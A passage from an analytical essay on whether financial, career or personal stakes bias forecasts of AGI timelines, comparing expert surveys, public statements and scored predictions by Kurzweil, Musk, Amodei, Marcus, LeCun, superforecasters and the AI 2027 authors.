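so their median forecast is 20 years away. If they learn nothing new in the next decade and AGI hasn't arrived, their median will still be 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the same general point, that some reasonable beliefs about the date of AI look no different after time has passed.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors as older, failed ones. They found 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and the gaps between when these were made and the dates they gave looked much like the gaps in the whole database. AI Impacts found a flaw in this reasoning. If equal numbers of people in 2000 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, only the ten-year predictions would have failed by 2015, so a list of failures would make the forecasters of 2000 seem to have expected AI sooner than they did. If failed predictions resemble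 the whole database despite this, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, so the comparison can't show that forecasters keep repeating a mistake.

More recent forecasts don't fit the twenty-year pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports three surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey (45 years away), by 2060 in the 2022 survey (38 years) and by 2047 in the 2023 survey (24 years).

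Forecasts on Metaculus have changed even more. In 2020, its users' median date for AGI was about 2070, roughly 50 years away. By early 2026 it was about 2033, roughly seven years away. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the RAND research institute that language models drafted and people checked. Metaculus's standard for AGI is easier to meet than many others, which helps to explain why its date is earlier than the researchers'. Sarma and colleagues also caution that the evidence for the twenty-year pattern comes from a limited dataset.

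These changes are evidence against a fixed habit, but not against every status motive. People who want to fit in will change their forecasts when the fashionable date changes. The researchers in the 2023 survey answered anonymously, so they couldn't impress anyone by giving the fashionable date, although they may have come to believe it.

### Public statements and surveys

The oldest predictions in the database suggest how misleading public statements can be. Only six date from before 1980, and all of them put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts calculated that the chance of this would be less than 2% if the six came from the same distribution as the later predictions. Taken alone, they suggest that early AI researchers were far too optimistic.

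In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled more than 60 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Their median answer was 50 years. Michie doesn't seem to have offered any choice between 20 and 50 years, so the true median could have been lower. Even so, his poll suggests that the views of the period's public optimists weren't typical of their colleagues.

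AI Impacts gives several reasons why early dates might get more publicity even if everyone is honest. People are more likely to state a view when they think others don't share it, which favours both very early and very late dates. Someone who expects AI within ten years has more reason to worry about it, and so to write about it, than someone who expects it in a century. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books.

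The topic people are asked to discuss can also keep their predictions out of a collection. Suppose ten authors write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will describe it, and a researcher will record their predictions. The others will leave it out, so nobody will record their later dates.

The same thing happened in an early version of the database, which counted one side of a bet as a prediction but not the other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The database included Kurzweil's side and left out Kapor's. AI Impacts later tried to correct such errors, but there is no similar correction for people who thought AI was impossible, because they gave no date. Armstrong found no prediction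 from before the 1990s that put AI more than 50 years away, and he thinks this is partly because sceptics at the time said it would never happen.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because people can answer with little effort, usually anonymously, and often agree to take part before they know the questions. AI Impacts therefore compared public statements with surveys and found that the statements gave earlier median dates, by less than a decade "at a very rough estimate".

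That gap could include deliberate exaggeration as well as selection. The comparison can't distinguish a founder who exaggerates from a sincere enthusiast who likes giving interviews. It would also miss wishful thinking, because anonymity doesn't remove it. Some public speakers may give later dates than they believe in order to seem sober, which would hide part of the exaggeration by others.

The gap is small compared with the effect of changing the question. Half of the participants in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within set numbers of years, while the other half estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach set levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied 17 years. Other participants estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every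 task, better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116, which is 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. A listener should check that a chief executive and a survey's participants were answering the same question before blaming a stake for the difference between their dates.

### Who answers a survey

Researchers can also ignore a survey, and those who consider the subject silly may be the most likely to do so. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the result would be for humanity. In the table, the dates are medians and the chances are averages.

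| Group | Replies | Even chance by | Chance that the result is extremely good | Chance that the result is extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 20% | 8% |

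People at the AGI conferences were the most likely to reply and gave the earliest date. They supplied 42% of all the answers, which helped bring the overall median down to 2040. The average of the four groups' medians is 2047. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two groups, so people there may have replied because they knew who was asking. The result depends heavily on which groups were invited and who answered. Müller and Bostrom also left people who ticked "never" out of the averages, although only 4% ticked it when asked about an even chance.

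The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, was among those who refused. He told Müller and Bostrom that even writing such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To check whether the survey was missing others like him, they picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email. Three answered. Two were from the group of most-cited authors and gave earlier dates than was typical for that group. The third, from the philosophy conference, gave a date for a 50% chance that was 55 years later than that group's median, though nine years earlier than its average, which a few very late dates had pulled up.

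Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected AI later, but noted that the sample was too small for confidence. The other 25 still didn't answer, so the check provides little information about their views, and they may include the people with the strongest objections.

Grace and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of people's opinions on whether they took part in the 2023 survey. They described it only vaguely in the invitation and offered $50 for completing it, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. Of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Most groups responded at similar rates, and the team found no sign of a bias large enough to affect the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so committed enthusiasts and campaigners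 can't have supplied most of the answers.

This approach covers far more people than Müller and Bostrom's emails did, but it can miss a different bias. If two researchers have similar careers and only the one who expects AGI soon answers, their group's response rate will look normal. Surveys of people who publish on AI also cannot include those who stayed out of the field because they thought it was unpromising.

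The people who run these surveys have stakes of their own. Müller and Bostrom told participants that the results would appear in Bostrom's book on superintelligence, and they ended their paper by calling for more research on its risks. Grace and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI safety. A surveyor who wanted early dates could choose the wording that produces them. Grace and colleagues reduced this risk by assigning the two wordings at random, combining the answers and registering their plans in advance. They also published the anonymised data, so sceptics can redo the calculations.

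### Differences between groups

The AGI conferences attracted people committed to building general AI, while many of those at the philosophy conference were critical of grand claims about AI. The two groups' median dates were only eight years apart, which suggests that their different stakes did not have a large effect on their timelines. The standard deviation within each group was more than 140 years, although a few extremely late dates account for much of that.

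Polls at two earlier conferences differed more sharply. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is much harder than passing that test, so the questions explain some of the difference. But people also choose which conferences to attend, and someone who answered "never" at Dartmouth would have had little reason to go to a meeting about building AGI.

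AI Impacts suggested another test for wishful thinking, which is whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Müller and Bostrom's four groups allow a crude version of this test. The AGI group gave the earliest date, but the Greek researchers gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome and one of the two latest dates. The AGI group also gave the highest chance of an extremely bad outcome. Four groups are too few to settle the matter, and a proper test would compare individuals. Still, the people who expected AI soonest seem to have expected a dramatic result, good or bad, rather than a good one in particular. Wanting their own subject to be important would explain that better than hoping for a good outcome would.

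Some differences between groups' forecasts have no obvious connection to what the forecasters stand to gain or lose. In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues report, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. If a survey had recorded only researchers' employers, and one company had hired mostly graduates of Asian universities, its employees' early forecasts could easily have been mistaken for an effect of owning its shares.

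Forecasts of danger also differ between groups in the direction we would expect if careers influenced them. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who specialise in threats to humanity's survival put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 4.75%. Experts on AI put it at 3%, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, at 0.38%. People who study such threats for a living benefit when others take the threats seriously. They may also have entered the field because they were already worried, or have learned something that the superforecasters hadn't. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI also considered disaster more likely, and the same three explanations are possible.

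To isolate the effect of money, a survey would have to compare researchers at AI companies with university researchers of similar age, specialty and background. Even if the company researchers predicted earlier dates, the reason could be self-selection rather than money, since people who expect advanced AI soon may be more likely to join these companies. Similar dates would be more informative, because they would suggest that neither money nor self-selection makes much difference, unless another influence cancelled them out.

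Even if forecasts differed clearly between employers, that would probably leave most of the disagreement unexplained. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Such coworkers have roughly the same financial stake, so knowing their employer would not be enough to predict which of them expect AGI soon.

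## Forecasts with a stake, checked against what happened

Most surveys collect forecasts for dates that haven't arrived, so they can't show whether people with a stake make larger errors. To test that, we need forecasts with a deadline that has passed and wording clear enough for someone else to score. Well-known people have made few such forecasts about AI, and some of the best documented forecasts of this kind are about cars and life expectancy.

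### Kurzweil's hope of outliving death

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948), the inventor who bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, hopes to live indefinitely. He has taken large numbers of supplements for decades and has arranged for the cryonics organisation Alcor to preserve his body if he dies. He expects human-level AI in 2029, the year he turns 81, and the singularity in 2045, the year he turns 97. He published the 2029 date in 1999, when an American man of his age could expect to live to about 78, so he would probably die before both dates unless medicine improved unusually fast.

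Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine matter most to his survival. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". Anyone still alive then could in theory live indefinitely, and Kurzweil would have been 63. But Dan Luu, who checked the records of several well-known futurists, found that life expectancy was growing by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. This was a delay of 18 years in the 15 years since his first forecast, but he could still hope to live to see it.

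This pattern fits wishful thinking, but Luu found that Kurzweil also rounded up in his forecasts of computer performance and economic growth, which affect his survival less directly. He may have applied one general belief in accelerating progress to all his forecasts. Hope could have strengthened that belief, but we can't tell from his record whether it did.

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions much more generously than others have. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the late 1990s. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% were correct, and 78% correct to the exact year.

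| Grader | Predictions | True or roughly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | A list from Wikipedia | 7% |

The figures for the first two groups of volunteers come from *Assessing Kurzweil* by Stuart Armstrong, who also tested the Maes-Garreau law and later organised the grading of the predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers called 52% of those predictions false and another 15% weakly false. One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes. Fear of death is a poor explanation for that mistake, because nobody needs such calls to stay alive.

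Much of the disagreement comes from how graders divide up and interpret the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treated the sentence as one prediction could give it zero. Vague wording leaves even more room for judgement, and Kurzweil has the strongest reason to interpret his own words generously.

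He also has a business reason to do so. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training in fast-moving technologies. Diamandis has also publicised the 86% figure. We therefore can't tell from Kurzweil's record whether any bias comes from a wish to survive, to sell courses or to protect his reputation.

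Other futurists who are not known for wanting to live forever did no better. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims. These scores suggest that making bold predictions matters more than fearing death, although Luu chose some of the more accurate forecasters from memory.

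Kurzweil's most famous forecast could still be nearly right. In 1999, his date of 2029 seemed extremely early, but by early 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was about 2033. Someone who ignored him because he wanted to live forever would have missed a forecast that many people without that hope now find plausible.

### Musk's self-driving cars

Elon Musk runs the car company Tesla and owns a large part of it. In 2022, he said that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being "worth a lot of money or worth basically zero". He has also predicted more dates for the arrival of self-driving than almost anyone.

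In October 2014, Elon Musk expected people to be able to fall asleep in their cars and wake up at their destination by about 2023. A year later, he said Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years, and in December 2015 he said two years. In April 2019, he predicted that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Between October 2015 and January 2021, he gave at least 15 dates for some form of self-driving, and Tesla missed every one.

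Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car who could stop it. By November 2026, its robotaxis were driving without a supervisor in five cities in Texas and three in Florida, but Tesla owners still had to watch the road in their own cars. Musk's two-year forecast from December 2015 was therefore wrong by more than eight years, and his more cautious forecast from 2014 would have been a better guide.

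Elon Musk was more accurate when the work was almost finished. In June 2025, he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house by 28 June, and it did. Engineers can see most of the remaining obstacles a few days before a demonstration, so hope and salesmanship have less effect on the date.

Musk's errors nearly all favour his company, but people also underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they have no investors to impress. In 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. Kurzweil also expected self-driving cars too early, by 2009, though he didn't run a car company.

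Ordinary overconfidence is a weaker explanation for why Musk kept naming dates a year or two away after so many had passed. Someone who wanted to know the answer would have learned to allow more time. In July 2023, he admitted he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, but still said Tesla's system would be better than a human driver by the end of the year. He may have been sincere each time, or he may have thought a near date would encourage staff and customers whether or not Tesla met it.

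Investors sued Tesla in 2023, claiming that Musk had misled them about autonomous driving. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024 after accepting that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. In terms of Kartik's model of lying costs, the legal penalty for naming an early date was small.

Musk also owns an AI company, xAI, and his AI forecasts have erred in the same direction. In 2024, he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this mostly false, but noted that it is hard to score because systems are much better at some tasks than others. In 2025, Musk predicted digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, by the end of 2026.

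### Amodei and the 90 percent

In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would probably be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. Within twelve months, he said, it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he expected programmers to keep deciding what to build and how. He didn't say whether he meant Anthropic's code or all the code in the world.

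If he meant all code, he was badly wrong. More than six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. It got an F, with an estimate from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached users. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but a true figure of 90% would have been hard to miss.

The forecast came closer at Anthropic but still failed. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, checked it about seven months later and estimated that AI had written about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. With single-use scripts included, the company-wide figure might also have been close to 90%.

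By May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Amodei therefore missed his deadline by months rather than years. A forecast that Claude's share would stay below 10% would have been much further off by mid-2026.

AI's share of code is also easier to raise than programmers' productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a human for the same job. It also suggests that AI may speed people up more than twentyfold on code they would not otherwise have bothered to write, which is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but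 that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anyone who took Amodei's forecast to mean that programmers would soon be nearly redundant would have been more wrong than the 80% figure suggests.

Like Kurzweil, Amodei judged his own forecast generously. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said that it was on many teams, but not uniformly. The Redwood post criticised him more for this assessment than for the original forecast, since he had a reason to claim both that he had been right and that progress was fast. It also noted that people often misquote him, for example by leaving out the "may" in his twelve-month forecast.

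The post also allows a rare comparison between someone with a large financial stake and an outsider, the post's author, on the same question. The author interpreted Amodei's words as a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. The author had predicted failure, and thought a full forecast would have beaten Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit". A bit is a factor of two, so the author would have given failure slightly more than a 70% chance. The author was more accurate, but one question isn't enough to tell whether this was skill or luck, and the author worked out the score afterwards.

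Anthropic has made a larger forecast that is still unresolved. In 2025, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. The two forecasts are so far apart that the result will be strong evidence against one of them, if both sides can agree on what happened.

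Forecasts by the heads of two other laboratories will take longer to check. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it was probably three to five years away. Hassabis set a demanding test by saying that the system should be able to invent something like relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Altman's statement came with no test, so he will find it easier to claim success.

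### Sceptics with a reputation to protect

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has been a prominent critic of language models for years, and he earns money from books and talks about their limits. A run of sudden breakthroughs would hurt his reputation. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten hard tasks for a bet about AI in 2027. In 2025, Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of that year. Taylor judged him correct, and thought that AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task but not four of the ten.

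This counts in his favour, but it was a fairly safe forecast. The tasks included writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize, and the deadline was less than a year away. A forecast that something very difficult won't happen this year is usually right, which is also how Caplan earned his perfect score.

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but LeCun thought that no text explains this, so a system trained only on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, people were showing language models that answered the question correctly.

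LeCun had a professional reason to doubt language models, because he was working on systems that would learn about the world from video. He chose his example to show what language models could never do, but one answered it correctly very soon afterward. His defenders can say that he meant physical understanding in general, which one correct answer doesn't prove. His interview may also have ended up in later training data.

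Marcus set a number and a deadline, while LeCun said "never". A forecast that something won't happen by a certain date can be right even if it happens soon afterwards, whereas a forecast of "never" can't be proved right by any date and is wrong as soon as the thing happens once. Comparing the two therefore shows more about how the forecasts were worded than about which man's stake distorted his judgement more.

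### People with less obvious stakes

Forecasters who don't own shares in AI companies have also made large errors. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people estimated the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% on average and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

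Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave the scores that AI systems reached a 7% to 20% chance, while the experts gave them 21% to 44%. The experts were more likely to have careers and reputations that depended on AI, yet their forecasts were more accurate. They may have known more. If their stake made them hopeful, it moved their forecasts towards the right answer in this case.

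Three years later, forecasters made the opposite error on some questions. In one survey, respondents predicted that the best AI system would fix 88% of the software bugs in a test called SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual amount.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that forecasters in 2025 who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher AI test scores than those who expected it later. Since many of the score forecasts were too high, people with short timelines probably made larger errors. But Epoch AI didn't think this should change forecasters' overall views much. Two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor guide to that.

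The people who have graded their own forecasts in the most detail expect AGI to be both near and dangerous. In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, gets more attention and probably more donations if people take the scenario seriously.

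AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with reality. On quantitative measures, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Slow progress on SWE-bench Verified surprised the group. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. According to a reply published by Second Thoughts, revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

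The group would have reported a more flattering pace of 75% if it had averaged the individual predictions rather than groups of related ones. It rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. It also reported that its timelines had lengthened during 2025. At 65% of the original pace, the jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

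A scenario also differs somewhat from a forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. By publication, the group's rough median for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2028, and Lifland's own date was later still. The public heard most about the earlier date in the title, 2027.

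Kokotajlo had already forecast AI well in 2021, when he described how it might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised that description as almost entirely right. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. His forecast of a rise in AI-generated propaganda was too early or simply wrong. Scott Alexander, who wrote the praise, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to be generous.

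### Errors by stake and direction

In the table, "too early" means that a forecaster expected AI or a related technology to advance faster than it did, and "too late" means the opposite.

| Forecaster | Main visible stake | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Survival, business and status | Life expectancy growing by over a year per year by 2011 | Still far off | Too early |
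| Musk, 2015 | Money | Fully self-driving cars in about two years | Driverless taxis in a few cities by 2026 | Too early by over eight years |
| Musk, 2024 | Money | AI smarter than any human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too early |
| Amodei, 2025 | Money | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | About 50% at Anthropic after seven months, over 80% after 14 | Too early by months |
| Altman, 2025 | Money | AGI by January 2029 | Not due | Unknown |
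| Hassabis, 2025 | Money and status | AGI in three to five years | Not due | Unknown |
| *AI 2027* group, 2025 | Career and status | Superintelligence scenario | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 | Too early so far |
| Marcus, 2025 | Status and career | No system solving more than four of ten tasks in 2025 | Correct | None |
| LeCun, 2022 | Career | Text alone never teaching a system that an object moves with its table | Correct answers within about a year | Too late |
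| AI experts, 2022 | Career, for some | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 | Too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Reputation for accuracy | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 | Too late |

Every error by someone with money or survival at stake went in the direction you would expect from that stake, and so did LeCun's. But this doesn't prove bias, because the superforecasters had no obvious reason to want slow progress and were still the furthest off on the Olympiad question.

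### Why these cases can't isolate a motive

People with a stake often have information that others lack. Amodei could see how his own engineers were using Claude months before outsiders could. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders recognised by 2020 that AI would keep improving with more computing power and data, when many people at OpenAI and elsewhere doubted it. If his account is accurate, one of his most important forecasts was right, and he later built a company on it. A fair record would include that forecast as well as the one about code.

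People rarely keep track of unremarkable forecasts that came true. Musk's dates for self-driving cars have been collected because he missed so many of them, and LeCun's example about the table became famous because it failed. Academic reviews can have the same problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including Kurzweil's predictions and critiques of AI by Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle. The cases come from both sides, but they were chosen from well-known examples, and forecasts usually become well known by being bold, influential or badly wrong.

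Forecasts that put advanced AI far in the future also haven't had time to fail, a flaw AI Impacts found in comparisons based on failed predictions. Taylor lists a 2025 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that AI able to do any intellectual task is still decades away or longer. Anyone who scores the record in 2026 will therefore find more people whose forecasts were too early than too late.

Taylor's list of forecasts for 2025 shows this pattern among people with no obvious financial stake. Of the 12 that Taylor scored, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, while the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models. Many of the overestimates came from people posting online, such as one who predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Taylor points out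 that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive.

Comparing Amodei with superforecasters is also unfair because they answered different questions. He predicted how people at a company like his would use a tool over six months, while the superforecasters predicted what AI could do in mathematics three years later. In a better test, laboratory staff, academics and sceptics would answer the same questions on the same day and be scored at the same deadline. Researchers would also have to follow people as their stakes changed, to separate the effect of money from that of self-selection.

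## Disputes over motive, and people whose stake changed

Nobody has followed a large group of AI forecasters while their stakes changed. The closest evidence comes from public arguments in which one side accuses the other of making claims out of self-interest, and from a few well-known people who gained or gave up a stake after making their views public.

### Whether short timelines are a scam

Jessica Taylor, who later scored the forecasts for 2025, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, she argued that several pressures push forecasts of AGI towards early dates. The leader of a large project has to claim that it is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AI can arrive soon. Fear of a rival also helps projects raise money, because governments and companies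 will pay to avoid coming second. People who say that AGI is far away meet hostility from the researchers they criticise. As a sign of how far the distortion had spread, Taylor mentioned a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

Taylor used "scam" to cover motivated reasoning as well as deliberate lying. She thought the process works in much the same way whether or not people know they are misleading others, and often works better if they don't.

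Taylor's main example of money following an early predicted date was the Human Brain Project. In a 2009 talk, its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Taylor wrote that the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union and was widely considered a failure by 2013.

This is only partly right. Markram gave the date, the money came later, and nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019 or by the time the project closed in 2023. But the European Commission didn't select the project until January 2013, and work began that October, so there had been little time for it to fail. The main revolt came in July 2014, when hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the project's aims and management. The EU eventually contributed about €600 million, roughly half of what supporters had hoped for.

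The order of events also doesn't show that Markram won the money because of the date he predicted. The Commission chose two projects in the same competition. The other was about graphene, an extremely thin form of carbon, and its backers had promised nothing as dramatic as an artificial brain within a decade.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which Taylor also discussed, supports her argument about rivals better. The Japanese government launched it in 1982 to create AI with computers that could follow many chains of logic at once. By 1992, the project had spent about $400 million without reaching its main goals. By then, fear of Japanese success had helped win funding for competing programmes in Britain and the United States.

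Taylor compared such fears to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. She called the gap a lie by the US Air Force. A reader objected that the source she linked to described failed intelligence and political manipulation, which needn't involve a lie. AI forecasters who exaggerate a rival's progress could likewise be mistaken rather than lying.

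Her evidence that the field punishes critics was weaker. AI researchers shunned Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that their methods would not lead to general intelligence. In 2018, several researchers attacked Marcus for sharing an article in which a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, seemed to agree with his old criticisms. Readers of Taylor's essay pointed out that Dreyfus's opponents thought AGI was close, while many of Marcus's opponents thought he was attacking a claim that hardly anyone serious had made. One of Marcus's opponents, the AI professor Zachary Lipton, replied that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was.

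Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, for about the reasons Taylor gave. But most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and he thought she could have written an equally convincing essay about a bias towards long timelines. Other readers suggested that researchers who remembered the funding collapses known as AI winters had reason to prefer late dates. They also suggested that a researcher could raise plenty of money by saying that AGI was remote but that ordinary uses of AI would transform the economy.

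Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the opposite essay equally well. She accepted that there were pressures towards long timelines, and said people could consider them alongside the ones she had described. Neither she nor Alexander measured how strong the opposing pressures were, so their exchange couldn't settle which way the field leaned.

Taylor and one of her critics also disagreed on a technical question unrelated to motive. Taylor argued for longer timelines partly by comparing human-level AI with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. She saw a 99% chance that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had needed games. The critic put the chance nearer 50%. That difference could easily put their dates decades apart.

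Six years later, a participant in the original discussion admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. They said AI's promoters, "whatever their incentives", had been right that people greatly underrated it, although "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. Forecasts on Metaculus also moved sharply towards earlier dates between 2020 and 2026. The executives in Taylor's survey could still be wrong, since their ten years don't end until 2029. Being right about the direction also doesn't show that a forecaster was unbiased, because someone paid to expect fast progress will seem perceptive whenever progress is fast.

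### Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing

Other critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger. One argument is that a product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Another is that talk of extinction helps companies secure rules they can accept, or delay stricter ones. Critics on the left popularised these arguments, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made similar ones.

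In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the idea that fear of extinction helps the industry by collecting what technology executives had said. He reasoned that if it did help, the heads of the biggest companies should have been encouraging it. Musk was the only one who explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about AGI appearing. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thought the threat of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI systems, compared AI to a microwave oven.

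Lovely also cites a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which describes a 2014 meeting where Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

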